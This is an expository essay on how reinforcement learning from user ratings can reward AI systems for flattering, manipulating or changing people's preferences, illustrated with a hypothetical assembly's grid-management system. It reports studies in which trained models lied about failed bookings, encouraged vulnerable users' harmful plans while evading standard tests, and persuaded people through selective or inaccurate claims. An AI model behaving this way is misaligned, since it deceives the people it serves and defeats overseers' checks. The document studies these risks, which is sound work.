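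Newspapers, teachers and spouses can also mislead the people who trust them, but not all of them dominate others. Domination requires arbitrary power, which the people subject to it have no effective way to check, and this excludes many of these cases. Readers can buy a rival newspaper, for example, while the assembly has only one source. It is less clear who holds the power over the assembly. Aytac notes that on some accounts domination requires an agent with intentions, while on others social structures can dominate without one. If the grid system has no intentions, the company that can retrain it may dominate the members.

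### Deferring to a better-informed adviser

A member might know all this and still prefer to follow the system's recommendation. People follow doctors and accountants this way without losing their authority, because a person who appoints someone to decide for her is using her right to decide. Requiring 100 citizens to master load forecasting before their votes counted would not make them govern themselves better.

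Millum's principle that the person with authority must decide for herself allows her to let someone else make the choice, as long as she really decided to do so. He describes researchers who invite a woman at a clinic in rural Nigeria to join a study of high blood pressure. She says that her husband makes those decisions, and comes back a day later willing to take part. She may have chosen to let her husband decide because she trusts him, or she may never have been free to decide for herself. It would help to know what would have happened if she had refused after he agreed.

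Deference also gives the adviser duties. According to the House of Lords, a husband whose wife looks to him for the major financial decisions owes her candour and fairness. He abuses his influence if he puts his own interests first when choosing for both of them. The same standard would require the grid system to be most forthcoming with members like the driver. It would have to tell him the cost of ending the mandate because he will never open an annex.

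The driver does not have to check the system himself, either. He could follow its advice because the nurse has compared its forecasts with the records and he trusts her. He would then be relying on something other than the system's own account, and he could stop following its advice if she changed her mind.

Deferring to the system on renewal is different from deferring to its forecasts. If it predicts too little demand for January, blackouts will expose the error. A mistaken recommendation to renew may never come to light, because the system will go on writing the briefings that describe how well renewal turned out. A member who lets it decide on renewal also gives up the vote she could have used to take back every other decision. If she does so knowingly and with good reasons, the choice is still hers under a procedural theory of autonomy. But she can have nearly all the benefits of the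 system's expertise by following its forecasts and getting advice about the mandate from somebody else.

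## Why training can reward AI systems for changing what people want

The grid system could have come to slant its briefings without anyone asking it to. Suppose its developers only wanted briefings that members found useful, so they asked members to score each one out of ten and adjusted the system to produce more of whatever scored well. Scores would rise if the briefings got better, but also if members became easier to please, and the developers would see the same rise either way. For example, a member who has stopped caring about the engineers' power to overrule the system would no longer mark a briefing down for ignoring that power.

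Computer scientists call this kind of adjustment reinforcement learning. A system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned a high reward. The usual methods assume that the preferences behind the reward stay the same.

### A model in which preferences can change

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states *S* that the world can be in, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *T* that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function *R*. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward over a planning horizon of *H* steps. Because *R* never changes, the model cannot represent a member who changes her mind about what makes a good briefing.

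In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and four co-authors add her to the model. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

*M* = ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*<sub>θ</sub>⟩

Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has a reward function, *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>, *s*<sub>t+1</sub>), which is the score she would give in that state to action *a*<sub>t</sub> when it takes the world from *s*<sub>t</sub> to *s*<sub>t+1</sub>. The transition function becomes *T*(*s*<sub>t+1</sub>, θ<sub>t+1</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>, θ<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>), so an action can now change the person as well as the world.

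Whether a system influenced someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. The paper's baseline is an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing at every step. A policy influences the person if it makes any sequence of cognitive states more or less likely than inaction would. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences the person, so there is no incentive in this sense if even one of those policies does not. Inaction is hard to define for some systems, such as the grid system, which has to send the assembly something.

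### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example is a man called Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. Bob as he was scores the content at −100, while the converted Bob scores it at +100. If Bob's current self gives the score at each step, and doing nothing counts as zero, constant influence adds up as follows:

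1. At the first step the original Bob scores the content at −100, and it converts him. The total is −100.
2. At the second step the converted Bob scores it at +100. The total is 0, the same as if the system had left him alone.
3. At the third step he adds another 100, and the system is ahead.

After *H* steps the total is 100(*H* − 2), so for a system that plans ten steps ahead, the expected total is 800 points if it converts Bob and zero if it leaves him alone, even though nobody has told it to spread conspiracy theories.

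Different scores would not resolve the conflict between the original Bob and the converted Bob. If the original Bob really hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could have scored the first step at −10,000. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could keep answering each other with more extreme scores indefinitely. Adding up the scores also treats a point from one Bob as worth the same as a point from the other, which philosophers dispute. No policy is best for both, because the original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and the converted Bob wants the system always to show it.

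A theorem in the paper shows that the third-step result also holds when the person has two possible cognitive states, nothing happens by chance, and the change is permanent. (Bob doesn't quite fit, because he reverts when left alone.) Suppose the system can earn a higher long-run average score per step from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one. Then, if the planning horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises the total of her moment-by-moment scores will change her. Changing her lowers the total by a limited amount, while the gain recurs at every step. If winning over the assembly lost the system 60 points through complaints and then earned one extra point a week, the system would make up the loss in 60 weeks, so the members' initial resistance would only delay the net gain.

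### Whose score counts

The problem in Bob's case arises when the system maximises the sum of his scores at each moment, Σ *R*<sub>θt</sub>. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to this, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

An alternative is to let the person judge every step at the end, since people often understand their choices better in retrospect. This final-score objective, Σ *R*<sub>θH</sub>, makes Bob's case worse. The converted Bob also judges the step that converted him and gives it +100, so training rewards influencing him even with a horizon of one step. The paper likens this objective to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots in which people compare finished responses and developers train the model towards the ones those people prefer. If a response changes a reader's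 views, the reader judges the response by the new views.

Using the person's initial preferences throughout, Σ *R*<sub>θ0</sub>, protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy under this objective is to keep him one. If he lost interest, the system would try to win him back, against his current wishes. The paper calls this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every year might not help, because a locked-in Bob may ask for more of the same. In the assembly, this objective would hold members to the views they had before they saw the system run the grid, even if good evidence had since changed their minds.

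Serving someone's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to write. Once he is living as a poet, he hates it and scores each further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have approved.

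The paper compares four more objectives (natural-shift, constrained, privileged and Pareto), which depend on judgements about which changes are legitimate.

### Clickbait and short horizons

Since the reward for influence comes later, an obvious remedy is to stop the system from planning for later rewards. A myopic objective rewards only the next step, as scored by the person's current self. Under this objective, the system leaves the original Bob alone, because influencing him would score −100, which is worse than doing nothing.

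Clickbait shows why making a system myopic is not enough to stop it from changing users. A user who trusts a recommender clicks on a misleading headline and gives it a high score, but she becomes disillusioned and gives lower scores from then on. A myopic system serves the clickbait anyway because it ignores those later scores. A system that plans further ahead serves ordinary news, at least until the last step, when there are no later scores to lose.

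YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon also gives a system time for slower kinds of influence, such as building a habit, which a system that plans one step ahead could never discover. In one case constructed in the paper, however, influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

The table shows what each objective rewards in the three examples when the horizon is long enough for influence to increase the reward. Where several policies tie, the table lists the least desirable one.

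| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at each moment | Convert him and keep him converted | Leave him alone | News, with clickbait at the last step |
| Final score | Convert him and keep him converted | Encourage him until the last step, then stop | News |
| Initial score | Leave him alone, or keep him converted if he began that way | Encourage him to be a poet | Clickbait throughout |
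| Next step only | Leave the original Bob alone, but keep a converted Bob converted | Encourage him to be a poet | Clickbait while the user still trusts the system |

These examples show that each objective can go wrong, but they don't show how often it does. They also describe the best-scoring policy, which training may never find.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training would produce such policies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards the highest-rated replies and away from the lowest-rated ones, then used the updated model in the next round.

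They used four settings:

- **Therapy.** Users described a temptation, such as drugs or theft, and gave good ratings to replies that supported it. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed, which users could not see. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of travelling.
- **Advice.** Users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying a cigarette. In the simulation they enjoyed it if they went ahead, which improved their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks.
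- **Politics.** Users revealed their opinions through their questions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Models from Google's Gemma-2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

The researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible. These users rewarded good advice, and their background descriptions suggested that they made their own decisions. The vulnerable users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This still happened when the vulnerable users were not described as gullible.

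Such targeting is hard to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original. If the grid system slanted its briefings for only two of the 100 members, someone checking a random sample might easily miss it, though two votes can settle a close decision.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried had mixed results. Adding safety examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to raise doubts about the trip instead, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit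 New York in such weather.

The experiment's main limitation is that no real person took part. Language models prompted by the researchers produced the ratings, and the researchers concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would rate harmful replies this well. Such users plausibly exist, but the experiment can't show that they do.

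The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and did not make the models noticeably more harmful, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem about long horizons. In the therapy setting, the model exploited a weakness the user already had. It was rated after a single reply, so it could not benefit from changing the user. The advice setting is closer to Bob's case, because the first reply could affect what the user did and so improve later ratings. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that training can reward exploiting people than that it can reward changing them.

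### Training on real users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained on feedback from real users: the heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, which users of the Meta AI chatbot leave on about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model, a program that scores replies, to predict how likely each reply was to receive a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, giving this prediction no weight, some weight or a lot of weight alongside helpfulness and safety, and compared them on at least a million live prompts each.

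Users left 9.7% more hearts with the moderate version than with the baseline, and 28% more with the strongest. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16% respectively. The replies became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The strongest version also began to say goodbye for no reason, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Users often leave a heart as a conversation ends, so farewells predict hearts. The training thus reinforced whatever correlated with hearts, including a habit that cuts conversations short. Han and colleagues did not measure whether the users changed.

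In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the launch, some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company trusted their approval. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

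In its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would refine its training techniques to steer the model away from flattery. It later promised to test for flattery before each launch and to treat personality and reliability problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. Under a policy like this, the grid system's operator would need more evidence than the members' high ratings to conclude that the briefings were good.

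The problem with ratings goes beyond one update. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, found that users tend to rate conversations favourably even when those conversations could distort their beliefs, values or actions. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for users' well-being, blames training that rewards short-term approval. Well-being is a better target, but if developers measure it by asking people how satisfied they are, a system could still raise the score by changing what satisfies them. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would give the system more time to do this.

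### Where flattery comes from

Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences increases it. Suppose a user states a false belief and the untrained model agrees with probability *p*. If training pushes gently towards higher rewards, with strength β, the probability of agreeing changes by approximately

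β × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting).

With β = 0.2 and a reward gap of 1, agreement rises by about 5 percentage points in a model that agrees half the time, but by only about 0.4 points in one that agrees 2% of the time. So training amplifies a tendency the model already has, and has little effect on a model that reliably corrects the error. If correcting the error earns more reward than agreeing, the same training reduces flattery.

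Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For roughly 30–40% of these prompts, agreeing with the user received a higher reward on average than correcting them. When they sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing with a false belief, just large enough to keep such agreement from increasing. This requires reliably detecting agreement, which is difficult when a model agrees by choosing what to mention.

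Other evidence suggests that most sycophancy arises before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Evidence about the earliest stage of training is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an early finding of sycophancy in models that had completed only that stage did not replicate on OpenAI's models.

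These results are compatible with the formula. If agreeing earns more reward on some prompts and less on others, preference training could raise or lower the total, as it did in the nine comparisons. Yang and colleagues also studied training on existing preference datasets, whereas OpenAI had added ratings from its own users.

The source of the ratings seems to matter. In three sets of human judgements, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that people preferred the more agreeable response only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. The gaps were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and were often largest where the user was right. But when users made unfounded moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points on a site where real users vote on responses, and only 3.4 points among paid workers who judged as if they had written the requests.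 This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that the bias towards agreeable responses is strongest when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, although the two sets of judgements differ in other ways. Members who rate their own briefings are also rating answers to their own questions.

Some flattery comes from sources other than human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that training one small model with automated judges told to value qualities such as empathy and supportiveness raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points, compared with judges told to play those qualities down. Across 14 models, adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, with no further training.

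### By-product, means or aim

A system can change people without gaining anything from the change. The myopic recommender does this when it loses a user's trust. Training for warmth may have a similar effect. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when users stated a belief. Developers who want a friendly chatbot do not intend either increase. The evidence is strongest for by-products like this, but it mostly shows changes in what models say rather than in the people who read it.

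In Bob's case, by contrast, the change is a means to a higher score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defines influence incentives to include by-products as well, because these can also do harm. An earlier, narrower definition depends on whether the system's score would be different if it could also set the person's preferences directly. The theorem shows that training can reward a system for changing people as a means to a higher score, and the advice setting comes close to showing a model learn to do this. The Meta and OpenAI cases show only that real ratings can reward a more pleasing manner. Neither company reported that its model had earned better ratings by first changing what users wanted.

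A system might also have its own aim of changing people, and pursue it even when doing so earned no reward. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of such an aim by having a model trained in the therapy setting write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning often described manipulating vulnerable users, nearly always for their supposed good. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and the researchers suspect that training had taught this one to justify whatever earned a high rating. The harmful behavior did spread to settings where the model had not been trained, which suggests something broader than a response to particular prompts but does not show that the model aimed to change people.

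The remedy would depend on which of these the assembly faced. If the slant was a by-product of, say, rewarding short summaries, the developers could reward complete ones instead. If it was a means to higher ratings, they would have to stop using ratings from members whom the briefings influence. A system with an aim of its own might keep slanting the briefings after both changes.

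## How much AI systems change beliefs, values and choices in practice

A slant in the grid system's briefings matters for the assembly's authority only if it changes the members' beliefs, values or choices. Researchers have measured such changes in real people, usually by asking their opinion before and after a conversation of a few minutes with a chatbot.

### Political opinions and voting intentions

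*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. Tens of thousands of UK adults held more than 91,000 conversations with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them towards one side, and then rated the statement again. Compared with a control group, participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side, and those who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points.

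Members of the assembly read briefings and don't chat with the system, so the study's test of written messages is closer to their situation. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% (2.94 points) more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, which implies that the message alone moved readers by about 7 points.

The effects faded but did not vanish. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

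Facts, or what looked like facts, accounted for much of the persuasion. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points, less than the 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o with different later training. The newest models in the study date from the first half of 2025, so its figures may understate what current systems can do.

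Hackenburg and colleagues also rewarded influence directly, by training a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's opinion. Their chatbots then gave whichever of at least 12 possible replies scored highest. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from roughly 6 points to 9, making it about as persuasive as a version of the much larger GPT-4o. Selecting replies for their influence therefore works on real people as well as simulated ones. But the researchers chose opinion change as the target, so the result doesn't show that a system rewarded for good ratings would learn the same strategy.

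Persuasiveness and inaccuracy tended to rise together. An automated fact-checker, which agreed closely with human professionals, rated 81% of claims across all models as accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate when the model was instructed to use facts and 78% otherwise. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by an estimated 15.9 points. In those conditions, models made 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

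The study offers some evidence that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. That is a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Checking every figure in the briefings might therefore do little to reduce their influence.

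Opinions about candidates moved less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after talking to a chatbot that favoured her, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

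The researchers repeated the experiment before elections in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 participants respectively, according to Scientific American. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that opposition supporters there moved by up to 10 points. Vargiu and Nai report that an experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced shifts of 10 points or more. People may have firmer opinions about Trump than about psychedelics. If so, their opinions about renewing a grid contract are probably more like their opinions about psychedelics.

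Vargiu and Nai compare these shifts with the effect of political advertising, which realistically changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. But the two effects are measured in different units. A Trump voter who moves 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale may still be far from voting for her, and the experiment measured attitudes and intentions rather than actual votes.

The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), but the warning did not prevent the effect. In all three countries, chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stick to the facts, and participants had no obvious way to notice the difference in accuracy.

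Vargiu and Nai doubt that the effects would be as large in real campaigns, where voters hear competing messages and can ignore a chatbot. Both are good reasons to be cautious about applying the results to elections. They apply less to the assembly, whose members get all their briefings from one source and have a duty to read them.

### Beliefs about conspiracies

Many people would welcome some of this influence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued either against it or for it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, average belief started at about 55 on a 100-point scale. It fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose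 by 13.6 points when the model argued for it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracies just as readily and changed beliefs by similar amounts.

Automated fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false, so decreases in belief mostly brought people closer to the truth and increases took them further away. The average size of the shift did not show which had happened. The two kinds of conversation differed more in how often they produced large shifts. When the model argued against their theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

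Telling the model to use only accurate arguments made a much larger difference. Promoting a theory then raised belief by just 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11. This is compatible with the finding that falsehoods added nothing to political persuasion, because there are usually true things to say on both sides of a political question, but much less true evidence for a false theory. The vote on the grid is a political question of this kind, so an accuracy rule would stop the system from inventing blackouts, but not from choosing the worst winter for every comparison.

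Costello and colleagues also tested whether a correction could undo the effect. They told participants who had heard arguments for a conspiracy that the model had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, which left it 5.8 points lower than before the study. One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after a conversation with the ordinary GPT-4o and fell to 10% after the correction.

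This is good news about false beliefs, but it could have two explanations. People may have recognised the deception and rejected it, or they may have believed whichever AI they talked to last. The correction included both an account of what had happened and new arguments against the theory, so we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right. The correction also needed specific falsehoods to rebut, and two years of accurate but selective briefings would contain none.

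### Choices with a manipulative assistant

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to make hypothetical decisions about purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful fitness tracker might be cheap at first but require a subscription that eventually exceeded the buyer's budget. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

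The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three assistants, all running on GPT-4o. The first was neutral and aimed to benefit the user. The second had a hidden goal, which gave it 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. The third had the same hidden goal and a list of manipulative tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

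| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Purchases: found the assistant helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
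| Emotional problems: found the assistant helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

Even users of the neutral assistant often switched to a harmful option, so that assistant is the fair baseline. The hidden goal raised the rate of switching by about 33 percentage points for purchases and 30 for emotional problems. Adding the list of tactics made almost no difference. A developer who tried to prevent manipulation by forbidding known tactics would therefore miss much of the problem.

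These effects look much larger than the political ones, but the decisions were also easier to influence. Participants chose among unbranded products for an imaginary user, with no money at stake and no earlier interest in the answer. The experiment shows that an assistant can influence what people choose when the choice is unfamiliar, but not that it could talk someone out of a preference she had held for years, or that the new preferences outlasted the session.

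### Moral judgements two weeks later

Changes in values are harder to measure, and the evidence is thinner. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated an act above 5, and for strictness if the rating was below 5.

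Among the 47 people who returned about two weeks later, the average rating of acts the chatbot had excused fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and was 6.8 at the follow-up. Only 26 of them had given ratings low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness. Their ratings of those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of cases discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed.

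The effects lasted, which is notable because, according to earlier research that Teng and colleagues cite, people who adjust their views to fit those of other humans usually drift back within about three days. Teng and colleagues also describe the effects as growing over time, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

However, the design has a weakness because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people rate again. The neutral conversations are an imperfect check on this drift, because they covered both high and low ratings, whose movements could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out drift as the explanation, but an experiment that also pushed some ratings towards the extremes would be more convincing.

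It is also unclear whether anyone's values changed. A participant who becomes more tolerant of the manager might care less about fairness, or might care just as much but now believe that the relative needed the job. Ratings of how severely the wrongdoer deserved punishment changed much less consistently, which suggests that the conversations did not reshape participants' whole moral outlook. Similarly, an assembly member who now objects less to automatic rerouting may still value human control.

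### What people write and what comes to mind

An AI system can also change what people say without first changing what they think. *Who's in Charge?* treats slanted text, such as the posts in the social media experiment that Buijsman and colleagues cite, as a harm in itself because it may not express its author's views. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which biased writing assistants also shifted users' attitudes on social issues, even though users had been told about the bias beforehand.

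People's beliefs can also change more than their public statements do. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts after their conversations. Arguing against a conspiracy had a large positive effect on the posts, whereas arguing for one had little effect. People may hesitate to repeat in public something they have only just begun to believe. If the members of the assembly are similarly cautious, their speeches could show less change than their secret votes.

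The effect of directing people's attention is harder to isolate. The persuasion experiments mainly measured how far people agreed with a statement. If someone supports a tax rise after a chatbot mentions hospital waiting lists, she may have learned a new fact about the lists or may just have started thinking about them. The finding that more claims bring more persuasion fits both explanations. So the assembly can't use these experiments to work out how much of its change of mind came from one consideration being kept at the top of every briefing.

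### Ordinary conversations with Claude

In these experiments, researchers usually gave the chatbot a side to argue or a goal to pursue. *Who's in Charge?* looked for troubling influence where nobody had arranged it, in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations and rated each for three kinds of risk:

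- **Reality distortion potential:** the conversation could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming that colleagues are spying on her.
- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgements to the AI, for example by asking whether her partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over decisions or actions that ought to express her own values, for example by sending a break-up message that the AI wrote.

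Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases among them. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

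The ratings are approximate. In more than 95% of test cases, the model's rating was within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a model could meet this standard while rating many mild cases as moderate. The 8% figure is therefore less certain than the sample size suggests.

Users often invited Claude's influence by asking "am I wrong" or "what should I do", and they rarely pushed back on the answer. Most of the potential to distort beliefs came from Claude agreeing too eagerly with what users already suspected, and little came from Claude making things up.

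An AI system can have the potential to distort a person's decisions without doing so. A patient depends on her doctor for both information and treatment, which gives the doctor the same potential, but a good doctor doesn't distort her decisions. To find actual distortion, the researchers looked for signs such as regret or action on a false belief. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, or roughly 720 and 270 conversations in the sample. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me". Others had ended relationships because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Most of the users with distorted beliefs still held those beliefs.

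The researchers detected no actual distortion of value judgements in this sample. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because their method depended on users recognising the harm and mentioning it in the same conversation. A user might recognise the harm a year later, or tell a friend instead. Someone whose values had changed completely might never recognise it, because she would assess the advice by her new values, like Beth after the dean's intervention. A single conversation also rarely reveals what a person valued beforehand. The researchers did find some cases in a separate collection of conversations that users had rated.

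### What approval is worth as evidence

That collection contained more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received higher approval than average, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. Approval was also above average for conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where the researchers found actual distortion of value judgements or actions, but low ratings were to be expected there because the researchers had often identified those cases by the users' regret.

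The pattern held across topics, so it doesn't arise only because people give higher ratings when they discuss relationships. But it doesn't show that people like being misled. People who leave ratings may differ from other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply to the same question. Some may also have wanted to defer and been glad to get a clear answer.

Better-controlled experiments found similar results. Costello and colleagues found that people rated the model's arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. People rated it as about equally unbiased in both cases. In the study by Teng and colleagues, participants found the persuasive chatbot no less likeable than the neutral one.

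Sabour and colleagues' figures suggest that a user's approval is weak evidence about whether an assistant has a hidden goal. For purchases, 97.5% of users said the neutral assistant was helpful, and 86.8% said the same of the one with a hidden goal. If an assistant is equally likely to be either kind, a user's report that it was helpful lowers the probability of a hidden goal only from 50% to 0.868 / (0.868 + 0.975), or about 47%. For emotional problems, the probability barely falls at all.

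A complaint is more informative. If the user says the assistant was not helpful, the same calculation for purchases raises the probability of a hidden goal to about 84%. This number is rough, because each group had only around 40 people and very few complained. But it suggests the assembly should pay more attention to a few dissatisfied members than to a high average score. Members may also dislike an honest briefing that contradicts them, so dissatisfaction does not always indicate a hidden goal.

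Bad incentives from user approval do not necessarily carry over into a trained model. *Who's in Charge?* tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, using 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement. Choosing the replies that the reward model scored highest did not greatly change the share that took over the user's judgement. The reward model was therefore less biased towards such replies than users' raw ratings would suggest, but it did little to prevent them.

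### From one conversation to two years of briefings

Researchers have measured how far one conversation changes opinions and, in a few studies, how much of the change remains weeks later. Any figure for two years of briefings is an inference, and the existing measurements are consistent with very different figures. Suppose each monthly briefing moves a member 9 points towards renewal, and 40% of the effect remains after a month. If the remainder keeps fading at the same rate, her support will never rise more than 15 points in total, however many briefings she reads. If the remaining 3.6 points are permanent, 24 briefings will add 86 points. Both calculations also assume that the last briefing is as persuasive as the first, which none of these studies tested.

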